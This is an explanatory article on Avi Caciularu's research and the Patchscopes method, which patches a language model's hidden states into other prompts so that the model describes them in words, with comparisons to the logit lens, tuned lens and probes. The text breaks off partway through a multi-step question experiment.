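# Avi Caciularu and Patchscopes: having language models explain their own hidden states

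## Avi Caciularu's research before and alongside Patchscopes

Avi Caciularu is a computer scientist at Google who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. He and Asma Ghandeharioun are joint first authors of Patchscopes, a 2024 method for having a language model describe its own internal numbers in words. A language model is a program that takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It does this through millions or billions of multiplications, and nobody can tell by looking at them why one token came out more probable than another. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Caciularu and Mor Geva, two of the five people behind Patchscopes, had earlier worked out a simpler way of reading a model's internal numbers, as lists of tokens. That work contains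 most of the ideas needed to understand Patchscopes.

By his own account, Caciularu took a bachelor's degree in computer science and electrical engineering at Tel Aviv University (2014–2018) and a master's in electrical engineering there (2017–2019) under David Burshtein, with whom he published on recovering signals from distorted communication channels. He then did a doctorate in computer science at Bar-Ilan University (2019–2023), where he worked with Ido Dagan, Jacob Goldberger and Arman Cohan. Between 2018 and 2023 he was a research intern at Microsoft, the Allen Institute for AI, Meta and Google, and in 2023 he took a permanent job at Google Research. His homepage gives his title as senior research scientist, while his Google Research profile, which places him in Tel Aviv, gives it as research scientist. The bibliography site dblp lists 38 conference papers up to early 2025. A minority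 are about interpretability, and the rest cover subjects including recommender systems and error-correcting codes.

Caciularu has written little about why interpretability matters, and in general terms. He calls explainability and interpretability "crucial for building transparent and trustworthy AI systems", and mentions this alongside his main aim of making language models more factual and consistent. In *Patchscopes*, a post on Google's research blog, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) argued that studying how a model represents what it has learned gives people better control over its behaviour and a deeper scientific understanding of it, and that this matters most where models make errors. Web and news searches found no statement by Caciularu on AI risk or governance.

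### Work on text and factual accuracy

Much of his doctoral research concerned questions that no single document answers. In *CDLM*, Caciularu, Cohan and colleagues (2021) built a model for such questions from Longformer, an existing model for long inputs. To save computation, Longformer normally updates most tokens using only neighbouring tokens (local attention) and reserves global attention, which connects a token to the whole input, for a few chosen positions. The team trained it further on sets of news articles about the same event, joined into inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. They masked 15% of the tokens for the model to predict and gave global attention only to those positions. If "alleges" is masked in one article, a sentence about "suing" in another can help the model recover it, so the training encourages the model to connect information across documents.

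On ECB+, a standard test of grouping mentions of the same event across articles, CDLM scored 85.6, compared with 84.4 for the best earlier system. A version that the team trained the same way on unrelated articles scored 84.1, which suggests that the relatedness of the documents mattered and that extra training alone was not enough. On plagiarism detection, CDLM scored 82.9, below the 87.4 of an older design.

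Three years later Caciularu, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *TACT*, tested whether language models could count and calculate over facts scattered through a text. The benchmark has 124 instructions, each with a single number as its answer. One asks how many weather forecasts in a text include temperatures between 50 and 91 degrees, and another asks for the sum of the squares of several stock-index gains. They also proposed a method in which one prompt turns the text into a table, a second writes a command for that table in Pandas (a Python library for data), and the model then answers using the text, table and command. GPT-4o got 30.1% right when it answered directly, 37.7% when told to think step by step, and 42.2% with this method. It reached 50.9% when given tables made by experts and 74.1% when also given the experts' commands, so writing the right command was a bigger problem for it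 than making the table.

Those scores are now out of date. The closest comparable recent figures come from *Oolong* (2025), a different and longer aggregation test. Gemini 3 Pro averages 78.7 on its synthetic half, but the score falls from 90.9 with 8,000-token inputs to 62.4 with 128,000-token inputs.

Caciularu also worked on three other joint projects in the same line of research. CoverBench (2024), by Alon Jacovi, Caciularu and six others, is a benchmark for checking complex claims. MDCure (2025), by Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, generates synthetic training instructions about sets of articles and filters them with a scoring model. Training on these instructions improved existing models' performance on multi-document tasks by up to 75.1%. MetaFaith (2025), also led by Liu, found that the doubt models express mostly doesn't match how uncertain they are, and that prompts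 modelled on human self-monitoring improve the match by up to 61%.

Aviv Slobodkin, Caciularu and colleagues reported in 2023 that when a model invents an answer to an unanswerable question, its hidden states often still encode that the question has no answer. If so, a model's output alone doesn't reliably show what it has computed.

### Layers, hidden states and the logit lens

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes a change and adds it to the vector. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is its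 vector after that layer.

After the last layer the model has to turn a hidden state into a prediction. For this it has an *output matrix*, W_U, with one row for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 rows in GPT-2). Multiplying the matrix by a hidden state h gives each token a score, the dot product of its row with h. These scores go by the name of logits. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

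p = softmax(W_U h)

In this formula, h can come from any layer, not only the last. Multiplying a hidden state from an intermediate layer by the same matrix gives a probability for every token, as if the model had to answer at that point. This method is called the *logit lens*, after a post on the forum LessWrong that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues cite in *Patchscopes* among earlier methods. *Vocabulary projection* is the broader term for multiplying any vector inside a model by the output matrix to see which tokens it favours. The logit lens applies vocabulary projection directly to an intermediate hidden state, with no training.

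Multiplying an intermediate state by the output matrix can work because layers only add to the vector, so the intermediate state has the same number of entries as the final one and already contains part of it. But training only scores predictions from the last layer, so an early state isn't guaranteed to give a meaningful result.

As a simplified example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. If the current state is h = (1, 0) and a layer adds the update (0, 2), the new state is (1, 2).

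| Token | Row of the output matrix | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.26 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.71 |
| car | (-1, 0) | -1 | 0.09 | -1 | 0.04 |

The update makes "dog" more probable than "cat", although the score of "cat" stays at 1. The probability of "cat" falls because the score of "dog" rises from 0 to 2, which multiplies the weight of "dog" in the softmax by e², or about 7.4, and the three tokens' probabilities must sum to one. "Cat" is still about 7.4 times as probable as "car".

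### Feed-forward layers as sums of readable vectors

In a real model, each update has hundreds of numbers, and it is far from obvious that they mean anything to a person. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu, Kevin Ro Wang and Yoav Goldberg tried to interpret the updates that come from the feed-forward layers. Geva and Caciularu contributed equally to the paper, which Caciularu worked on as an intern at the Allen Institute for AI.

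Their starting point is a way of rewriting what a feed-forward part computes. Its output is a weighted sum:

FFN(h) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + ... + m_n v_n

Each v_i is a *value vector*, a part of the model's weights that stays the same for every input. Its coefficient m_i depends on the text. To compute m_i, the model takes the dot product of the current hidden state with a second fixed vector, the key that belongs to v_i, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors in every layer, or about 37,000 in all. In the toy case, the update (0, 2) could be a single value vector (0, 1) with a coefficient of 2.

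Projecting a value vector v_i onto the vocabulary, by computing W_U v_i, gives every token a fixed score. Anyone can rank the tokens by these scores and inspect the ranking without running the model on any text. The coefficient m_i sets how much the scores affect the prediction for a particular input. Adding m_i v_i to the hidden state multiplies a token's weight in the softmax by e raised to the power of m_i times the token's score. A positive product raises the weight and a negative product lowers it.

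That is algebra, and it holds for any vector. GPT-2 also rescales its vectors at points the algebra leaves out, but Geva and Caciularu's team checked that their findings hold despite this. To test whether the rankings are meaningful, the team sampled ten value vectors from each layer of two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 top-scoring tokens for each vector and described any pattern that at least four tokens shared. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" near the top. Another had "kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds" and "hours".

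The annotators could fit 55.1% of the top tokens in WikiLM and 37% in GPT-2 to some concept. People are good at finding patterns in noise, so the team also had random vectors annotated, drawn to have the same mean and spread as the real ones. For these, the shares were 22.7% and 16%. The shares for the real vectors were more than twice as high, which is decent evidence that the method picks up something, although the comparison rests on only ten random vectors. Most of GPT-2's top tokens were still left without a label. Geva and colleagues regard their figures as underestimates because the task is hard. A single vector took 8.5 minutes on average, and some patterns, such as villages in Europe near rivers, need outside knowledge to spot.

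Splitting the output into value vectors turned out to be essential, because the whole output is close to unreadable even where many of its value vectors are readable. When the annotators looked at projections of whole feed-forward outputs, they could match only 11.8% of GPT-2's top tokens to a concept, excluding punctuation and very common words. That is below the random baseline.

The authors next asked whether a token reaches the top of the ranking because its own score is pushed up or because its rivals' scores are pushed down. They took 2,000 passages that the models had not seen in training, switched to a larger GPT-2 with 24 layers, and looked in each layer at the ten value vectors with the greatest weight. When the token that the model would eventually predict took first place for good, the mean score it received from those ten vectors was 1.3, and the highest was 8.5 on average. When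 a token lost first place, its mean score was only 0.1. Tokens mostly lost first place because others overtook them, as happened to "cat" in the toy case, rather than because they were pushed down. In the last layers, however, some vectors sharply lower the score of the leading token. The authors trace most of this to 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors, which favour either very rare or very common words.

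#### Steering the output and stopping early

If value vectors promote concepts, then raising a vector's coefficient should bring more of its concept into the text. The team tested this on toxic language. They searched the rankings for vectors that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes. They picked ten and fixed their coefficients at 3, a fairly high value. GPT-2 then continued 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to draw out very toxic text, and an automatic grader, the Perspective API, scored the results.

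The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 47%. Self-debiasing, an earlier method that lowers the probability of undesirable words, reduced it to 37.2%, and a list of banned words reduced it to 46.9%. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3, while self-debiasing raised it to 23.9.

This is stronger evidence than the annotation because the team changed the model and the text changed in the predicted direction. But when the grader, rather than a person, chose ten non-toxic vectors, toxicity fell only to 52.7%, so the result depended a good deal on which vectors the person picked. Some of the improvement may also come simply from polite words crowding out others. The team says that the method reduces toxic text without eliminating it and should not go into real use without further work. In their joint ethics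 statement, they add that language models in general should not be used in critical systems without caution and monitoring.

The second application saves computation by skipping layers that wouldn't change the prediction. In WikiLM, the final prediction often becomes the top candidate several layers before the end and stays there. To detect when this has happened, Caciularu and his coauthors grouped the model's value vectors into 10,000 clusters by similarity. Using 10,000 example texts, they recorded which clusters were most active at each layer when the prediction had settled and when it had not. For a new text, the rule compares the ten most active clusters at each layer with these records, and stops once they are more like the settled cases.

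Stopping early gave the same prediction as the full model 94.1% of the time and saved 20% of the computation, or about 3.2 of 16 layers. Classifiers trained on the hidden states themselves did about as well, with 94.4% accuracy and 18.8% saved, so the rule is no great advance in efficiency. But the similar results show that a handful of value vectors carries about as much information on whether a prediction has settled as the whole hidden state does.

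These experiments leave several limits unaddressed. The study covers feed-forward layers but not attention. Value vectors may also combine into meanings that none of them has alone, and nobody can check every combination because their number grows exponentially. Tokenization is another limit, since a vocabulary full of word fragments is harder for a person to read.

### LM-Debugger

In the same year Geva, Caciularu and six colleagues turned the method into an interactive tool, LM-Debugger. A user enters text and sees, layer by layer, which tokens the hidden state favours and which value vectors the feed-forward parts are adding, each with its own top tokens. The team used it to follow how GPT-2 resolved a word with two possible senses. The user can also find a few vectors that promote a concept, change their weight and see how the prediction changes. This extends the toxicity experiment to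 any concept the user can find in the rankings. The team released the code publicly, with a demonstration running on GPT-2.

The output is always a ranked list of single tokens, which a person still has to interpret. The vector with "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top also has "sushi" on its list, so its concept could be drinks or something wider. A name that spans several tokens never appears as a unit. "Paris" and "France" can appear side by side, but it takes a sentence to express that one is the capital of the other.

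## How Patchscopes works and how earlier methods fit into it

Patchscopes uses a language model to interpret hidden states, a task that vocabulary projection leaves to a person. A researcher takes a hidden state from a model's run on one text and inserts it into a run on a second text that prompts the model to put the state into words. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Adam Pearce, Lucas Dixon and Mor Geva and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

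*Patching* means replacing a model's hidden states during a run with states from elsewhere. Before Patchscopes, researchers had used it mostly to locate information within a model. The team proposed using it to read that information out.

### The four steps

1. Run a model on the *source prompt*, the text under study, and pick one hidden state: that of a particular token after a particular layer.
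2. If necessary, transform this state, for instance with a matrix that makes it resemble the states of another layer or another model.
3. Run a model on the *target prompt*, a second text with a placeholder such as "?" or "x", up to a chosen target layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's hidden state at that layer with the state from step 2, and let the model compute the remaining layers and generate text.

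In the paper's notation, (S, i, M, ℓ) identifies the state under inspection, h, by its source prompt S, token position i, model M and layer ℓ. A second tuple, (T, i*, f, M*, ℓ*), defines the intervention: the target prompt T, the placeholder's position i*, the transformation f, the model M* that runs on the target prompt, and the target layer ℓ*. The patch sets the placeholder's state at layer ℓ* to f(h).

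M* is the *verbalizer*, the model that turns the state into words. It can be M itself or another model. If its hidden states have a different length from M's, f must also convert h to that length. In the simplest case, f is the identity function, which leaves h unchanged. A *Patchscope* is a particular choice of these settings.

In their blog post, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun take the hidden state of "It" after layer 4 from the source prompt "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…". The target prompt is "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", which the team calls a *token-identity prompt*. The words are random, but each appears twice, and a language model tends to continue the pattern, so it should repeat whatever word stands in place of "?". When the state of "It" replaces the state of "?", the model outputs "Patchscopes". That word appears nowhere in the target prompt, so the state of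 "It" already carried information from the previous sentence by layer 4.

Different target prompts can draw different information from the same hidden state. In an example from the Caciularu and Ghandeharioun conference slides, the source prompt is "Cape Town is located in the country of", and the hidden state is taken from layer 3 at the city's name. When this state is patched into "Tell me a story about X", the model writes a story about a girl in Cape Town. With "Generally, the weather in X", it describes mild winters and warm summers, and with "The latitude and longitude of X", it gives a pair of coordinates.

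### What the design guarantees

Once the hidden state has been patched into the target prompt, the model has no other access to the source prompt. Anything in the output that is specific to the source prompt must therefore have come through the patched state, unless the target prompt repeats the source text. The framework also allows the two prompts to be the same, in which case this conclusion doesn't hold.

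The authors state that the patched state need not contain everything in the answer, because the layers after the patch can add information. A Patchscope therefore shows whether something can be decoded from a state with the help of that later computation. In the Cape Town example, the model gives a latitude of about −28.6, but the city lies near −33.9, almost 600 kilometres further south. The later layers could produce coordinates, right or wrong, from a layer 3 state that only identified the city.

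The placeholder can also affect the output. A patch at layer ℓ* doesn't change the placeholder's states in earlier layers, and tokens generated later can still attend to them. The team calls this placeholder contamination. It can't affect the first generated token if the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, but it can affect a longer description.

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, an interactive article from Google, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with the same layer for source and target, and moving to an earlier target layer for open-ended descriptions. They write that they have no general guidelines yet and that complex questions may require testing many configurations.

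### Earlier methods as special cases

The logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate state directly by the output matrix, is a Patchscope with the last layer as its target and no transformation (f(h) = h). The target prompt doesn't affect the result, because other tokens can influence a token's state only through attention, and no attention remains after the last layer. The model just computes softmax(W_U f(h)).

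Two other methods keep the last layer as the target and change only f. They address a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that a state means the same thing at every layer. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) used linear regression to fit a matrix A for each layer, called a linear shortcut, that brings Ah as close as possible to the model's final state. At every layer up to the 44th in a 48-layer GPT-2, Ah predicted the model's next token with over 20% higher precision than the unchanged h.

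Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often just returned the input token in more than half the layers. Their *tuned lens* applies an affine map, Ah + b, to the hidden state h before the output matrix. They trained the map to make the resulting probabilities match those from the last layer as closely as possible, rather than to reproduce the last layer's hidden state.

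The paper's settings for these and three other methods are below, with the token-identity Patchscope added for comparison. In all of them, M* is the same model as M.

| Method | Target layer | Transformation | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | last | none | irrelevant |
| Linear shortcuts | last | linear map | irrelevant |
| Tuned lens | last | affine map | irrelevant |
| Future Lens | same as source | linear map | fixed or learned prompt |
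| Causal tracing | same as source | none | source prompt plus noise |
| Attention knockout | several | state becomes zero | source prompt |
| Token-identity Patchscope | same as source | none | repeated random tokens |

The Future Lens row combines two methods. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether several upcoming tokens can be predicted from one hidden state. One of their methods trains a linear map and uses no prompt. Another inserts the state, unchanged, into an unrelated prompt at the same layer. For example, they take the last state of "Madison Square Garden is located in", insert it at the end of "Please, tell me something about", and check whether the model continues with "New York City". When they used ten trained vectors as the prompt instead of words, they recovered upcoming tokens from GPT-J with more than 48% accuracy at the best layers, compared with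 20.1% for a baseline that guesses each token from the previous one.

This second method is almost a Patchscope. The Patchscopes team describes it as contemporary work and says its own contribution is a configurable way to decode many kinds of information by patching.

Causal tracing fits the scheme well. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. They first run the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then run it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from answering correctly. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore a single hidden state from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

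Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. In Patchscopes terms, the clean sentence is the source and the noisy one is the target. This method measures how much a state affects the answer, but it doesn't describe what the state contains.

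Attention knockout fits poorly into the Patchscopes framework. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to trace how information moves between tokens. They blocked one token from attending to another at certain layers and checked whether the prediction got worse. When they blocked the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. But blocking attention this way leaves the subject's hidden state intact and available to every other token, whereas setting the state to zero, as in the table, would remove it for all of them.

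The other two papers the team cites for this row don't match it well either. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used average values instead. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) preferred values from a run on a different input and used zeros only for comparison.

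### Probes and the value of a common notation

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from hidden states. To test whether a model's hidden state for a country's name contains its currency, a researcher collects states for many countries, labels each with the right currency, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy suggests that the states contain the information and that it is easy to extract. But probes need labelled examples and can only predict labels from their training set.

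The Patchscopes paper is unclear about whether a probe counts as a Patchscope. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun include probing in an overview of earlier methods, and the caption says that many such methods can be viewed as Patchscopes. Hussein and colleagues also count it among the methods that Patchscopes unifies. But the Patchscopes appendix, which lists the settings for each method, has only "N/A" for probing. A standard probe has no target prompt or verbalizer, so there is little to fill in. In the experiments, the team uses probing as a baseline and tries to outperform it at extracting facts.

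Probes could be made to fit the framework because f may be any function, including one trained on other data. For example, f could turn each label a probe predicts into a vector for which the output matrix gives that label's token the highest score. But almost any method of reading hidden states could be included this way, which would make the term "Patchscope" nearly uninformative.

The authors write that the notation is "not in itself a contribution". They value it because it connects methods that seem unrelated, makes improved versions easy to devise and shows which combinations nobody has tried. Their example of the first benefit is the link between the logit lens and attention knockout, but this is a poor example because attention knockout fits the notation only loosely. The case for the other two benefits is better. The token-identity Patchscope differs from the logit lens only in its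 target layer and target prompt, and the table makes it obvious that one could change them.

The scheme also covers at least one later method. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which uses a matrix of a hidden state's estimated effects on the model's output, averaged over a thousand prompts. This amounts to another linear f with the last layer as target. The argument for it is that the tuned lens learns correlations, and so tends to skip to the final answer when a model works through unspoken intermediate steps. The Patchscopes notation can express either choice of f but gives no reason to prefer one.

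The wider field has not adopted Patchscopes as the general category. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with Geva among its senior advisors, gives Patchscopes its own section alongside the logit lens, tuned lens, Jacobian lens and probing. The unification is best judged by whether it leads to new methods that perform well.

### Predicting the next token from earlier layers

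The team first tested how early in a model's computation its next token is settled. They compared the token-identity Patchscope with the logit lens and a tuned lens on LLaMA2 (13 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion), GPT-J (6 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). They drew 12,000 random samples from the Pile, a large collection of training data for language models, and used 10,000 to fit the tuned lens and 2,000 for testing. They cut the samples to varying lengths so that the inspected token would not always be at the same position.

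*Precision@1* is the share of cases in which a method's top token is also the full model's top token. *Surprisal* is −log p, where p is the probability that the full model gives to the method's top token. Lower surprisal is better, so a wrong token scores better when the full model gives it a higher probability. In the earlier example with three tokens, the logit lens ranks "cat" first before the update, while the updated state gives "dog" a probability of 0.71 and "cat" 0.26. If the updated state is the final one, "cat" counts as a miss for precision@1, and its surprisal is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. The surprisal for "dog" would have been about 0.34.

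From layer 10 upward, the token-identity Patchscope outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens on all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Every method did worse in the first ten layers. In those layers, the Patchscope matched the logit lens, and the tuned lens did slightly better than both, which the authors attribute to its training. They expected low scores in these layers, where the model is still processing the input.

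The result doesn't depend much on which tokens the prompt repeats. On LLaMA2, five random sets of tokens gave stable scores, especially in the upper layers. The team also tried a target prompt with no examples to copy, only padding followed by a single token. This prompt did worse overall, so the repetition pattern improves the result beyond what the extra layers of computation do.

Those extra layers still complicate the comparison. The logit lens and tuned lens skip the layers between the inspected state and the output, while a patched state goes through all the remaining layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a state from layer 18 gets ten more layers of processing. The authors note this additional computation but conclude that early states mostly carry the prediction already, regardless of context. The scores are consistent with that conclusion, but they would also be consistent with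 early states holding information that later layers turn into a prediction.

The test also used a different tuned lens from the original. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun fitted its map by least squares to match final states, as Yom Din and colleagues had done. Belrose and colleagues trained the original to match final predictions, which both metrics measure, and used far more text (250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each). In GPT-J, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so each number the map outputs depends on 4,097 fitted coefficients. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun used 10,000 examples, fewer than two and a half per coefficient, which raises the risk of overfitting. A tuned lens trained in the original way might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment can't show by how much.

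Another difficulty is that the outputs can be ambiguous. In the blog post's example, the token-identity prompt shows what "It" refers to, but in this experiment the same kind of prompt shows which token comes next. The authors explain, in discussing a later experiment, that states shift toward predicting the next token as they move up the layers. That is plausible, but it means that a single output word doesn't reveal whether it is what the current token refers to or a prediction of the next one.

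*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies the prompt with three different sets of words, because words from the prompt can otherwise show up prominently in the results. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) compares the prompt with the logit lens on Llama 3 (3 billion parameters), to see whether intermediate results appear inside the model when it applies one function after another. The two methods gave broadly similar results, so the Patchscope's large lead at predicting the next token may not carry over to other questions.

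## What Patchscopes found about facts, names and multi-step questions

The logit lens can predict the next token from an intermediate state, though less accurately than a Patchscope in most layers. The other experiments in the Patchscopes paper cover tasks for which the logit lens's ranked list of tokens is poorly suited, such as extracting a particular fact about a country, or a description of a person, from the hidden state of the name.

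### Extracting facts

In one example, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun ran GPT-J on a snippet of Wikipedia text that mentions the United States and saved the hidden state of "States", the last token of the name. They then patched this state over the "x" in "The largest city in x" and checked whether New York City appeared in the next 20 tokens.

They drew the facts from an existing collection of 33 relations, such as companies and their CEOs, and kept only the facts that GPT-J could complete from an ordinary prompt. For each fact they sampled five snippets of up to 20 tokens. After they dropped relations with too few examples, 12 tasks and 1,453 datapoints remained.

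The competitor was a logistic regression probe, which gives each possible answer a score by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The team trained one for every layer and task on two thirds of the examples and tested it on the remaining third, rotating the thirds. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over all source layers:

| Task | Probe | Patchscope | Significantly better |
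|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | neither |
| Fruit, outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | Patchscope |
| Object superclass | 65.6 | 54.8 | probe |
| Substance phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | Patchscope |
| Task done by tool | 10.1 | 48.1 | Patchscope |
| Company CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | Patchscope |
| Country currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | Patchscope |
| Food from country | 5.1 | 63.8 | Patchscope |
| Player's position | 75.9 | 72.2 | neither |
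| Player's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | neither |
| Product by company | 58.9 | 63.2 | neither |
| Star constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | neither |

The scoring favoured the Patchscope. It was counted as correct if a patch at any of GPT-J's 28 layers produced the right answer somewhere in the 20 tokens, while the probe made a single prediction. If each target layer had an independent 3% chance of producing the answer by luck, at least one of the 28 would succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁸). Real layers aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller, and it depends on the task. A lucky match is unlikely for the name of a company's CEO, but more likely for the phase of a substance, which has only a few possible values.

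The probe was also short of data, since half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. Even for currencies, where Caciularu and Ghandeharioun report 83 source prompts and 14 classes, it had about four training examples per currency. Its score of 17.7% is therefore weak evidence of how easily a well-trained probe could read currencies from the states. It does support the more practical claim that a Patchscope can work where there are too few labels to train a probe.

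The probe scored zero on seven further relations, which the team left out of the main comparison because they had too few training examples. The Patchscope scored 61.6% on capital cities and 67.8% on largest cities. More data might not have helped the probe there, because almost every country has a different capital and a probe can't output one that is missing from its training set.

The significance tests also call for some caution, because they treat the accuracy at each layer as a separate observation. Neighbouring layers of one model hold similar states, so the p-values (below 0.00001 for all six wins) overstate the certainty. This matters little for CEOs, where the gap is wide.

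The averages also hide differences between layers. The Patchscope did consistently better than the probe in early layers, and nearly all the cases where it did worse were in late ones. Across eight tasks, Hussein and colleagues found the Patchscope ahead in early layers on seven, and the probe ahead in some later layers on four. The authors attribute the weaker late-layer results to a shift toward next-token prediction in late states, which makes other facts harder to extract. They suspect that a more complex transformation f could recover these facts, but did not try one.

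As with Cape Town's coordinates, the remaining layers may have supplied the answer. GPT-J had already learned all these facts, so a state that only identified the United States could be enough for those layers to produce the answer.

### Following a name through the layers

If identifying the subject is enough, then the layer at which a hidden state starts to identify it matters. A name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" spans several tokens, and the model has to combine them before the last token can represent the person.

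The team took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame. The source prompt was just the subject's name. The target prompt gave three example descriptions ("Syria: Country in the Middle East", then similar entries for Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung) and ended in "x". At each of the first ten layers, the team replaced the hidden state of "x" with that of the name's last token from the same layer.

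In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the last token is "Wales". At layers 1 and 2, Vicuna 13B produced "Country in the United Kingdom", and at layer 3 "Country in Europe". The output at layer 4 described a title held by queens, and at layer 5 the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales. The output didn't name Diana until layer 6, where it also gave her dates and mentioned her marriage to Prince Charles. The hidden state of "Wales" seems to take in the earlier tokens gradually, starting with the nearest.

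The early descriptions of other names are stranger. Pythia 12B's descriptions of "Alexander the Great" start with Great Britain, move to the Wall Street Crash of 1929, and reach the ancient ruler at layer 5. For "Will Smith", Vicuna's first description is of the Smithsonian museum, and Pythia's is of the gunmaker Smith & Wesson.

The generated text begins with "sonian", so the model was completing the word "Smith" in the target prompt. This shows that the layer 1 state still represents little more than that token. The museum comes from the verbalizer's completion, and its appearance doesn't mean that Vicuna briefly represents the actor as a museum.

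Across all 400 names, the team compared each description with a short one from Wikipedia using RougeL, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. They were much lower for rare entities. RougeL can score a correct description low if it uses different words, but a measure based on meaning showed similar trends.

The fall after layer 5 is odd, because information about who someone is shouldn't disappear a few layers after the model has identified them. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun suggest that placeholder contamination causes it, since a later patch leaves more of the original states of "x" in place. "Paris Hilton" is the clearest case. Vicuna describes a type of pasta at layer 1 (apparently completing "ton" as "rigatoni"), then the hotel chain, and then the socialite at layers 5 and 6. At layer 7 the description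 becomes "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and by layer 10 it is "x is a placeholder".

Outputs like these leave little doubt that contamination happens. It is less clear whether contamination explains the whole decline, because the source and target layers rose together, so the source states were also changing. Contamination also does not affect every name. Vicuna still described Queen Victoria correctly at layer 10, and none of the Pythia examples in the paper shows the problem.

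Hussein and colleagues later patched states from every layer into the first layer of the target prompt, which leaves almost nothing of the placeholder for later tokens to attend to. They had another language model score the descriptions and found that names typically resolve in the first 20 of 40 layers. But this approach puts a state from deep in the model where the model normally has an early one. Barez and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a key limitation of Patchscopes because a patched state can push the model's activations outside their normal range.

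The original paper left open whether a different placeholder would help. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) tested several placeholders in a different patching task and found that the choice made little difference, as long as the token was neutral and the tokenizer treated it consistently. Patching further from the placeholder made the results worse. If the same is true for descriptions, replacing "x" with another symbol won't solve the problem.

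### A larger model as verbalizer

A small model's descriptions may be poor only because it is a weak writer. The team therefore patched hidden states from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B. This is difficult because the two models represent information differently and use vectors of different lengths.

The researchers first tested whether hidden states could be transferred from a smaller model to a larger one by repeating the next-token test across models. They trained affine maps from the smaller model's layers to the larger model's. Precision@1 reached about 0.7 for the Vicuna pair and 0.8 for a pair of Pythia models. It was highest when the patch went into an early layer of the larger model, and also higher when the source and target layers were at corresponding depths.

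On names, Vicuna 13B's descriptions of Vicuna 7B's states were generally closer to Wikipedia's than Vicuna 7B's own, for both popular and rare entities. Using the larger model did not help with Pythia, whose 12-billion-parameter version was already worse at this task than its 6.9-billion-parameter version. Caciularu and his coauthors speculate that the larger Pythia is biased toward producing output at the expense of interpreting its input, but they did not test this.

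So size alone doesn't make a good verbalizer. The Vicuna result is also hard to interpret, because the larger model may score higher either by extracting more from the state or by knowing more about the entity once it has recognised it. RougeL can't distinguish these, and a higher score for the second reason would reveal little about what the smaller model represents.

### Rerouting multi-step questions

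The last experiment uses patching to correct a model's errors on prompts such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". A model may have stored the facts that Microsoft created the language and that Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, yet fail to combine them. The word order makes this harder because tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, and "The current CEO of" comes before the words that identify the company.

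The team's remedy was to work out the company first and then insert it where the question needs it:

1. Run the model on "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and save the last token's hidden state, which probably represents Microsoft.
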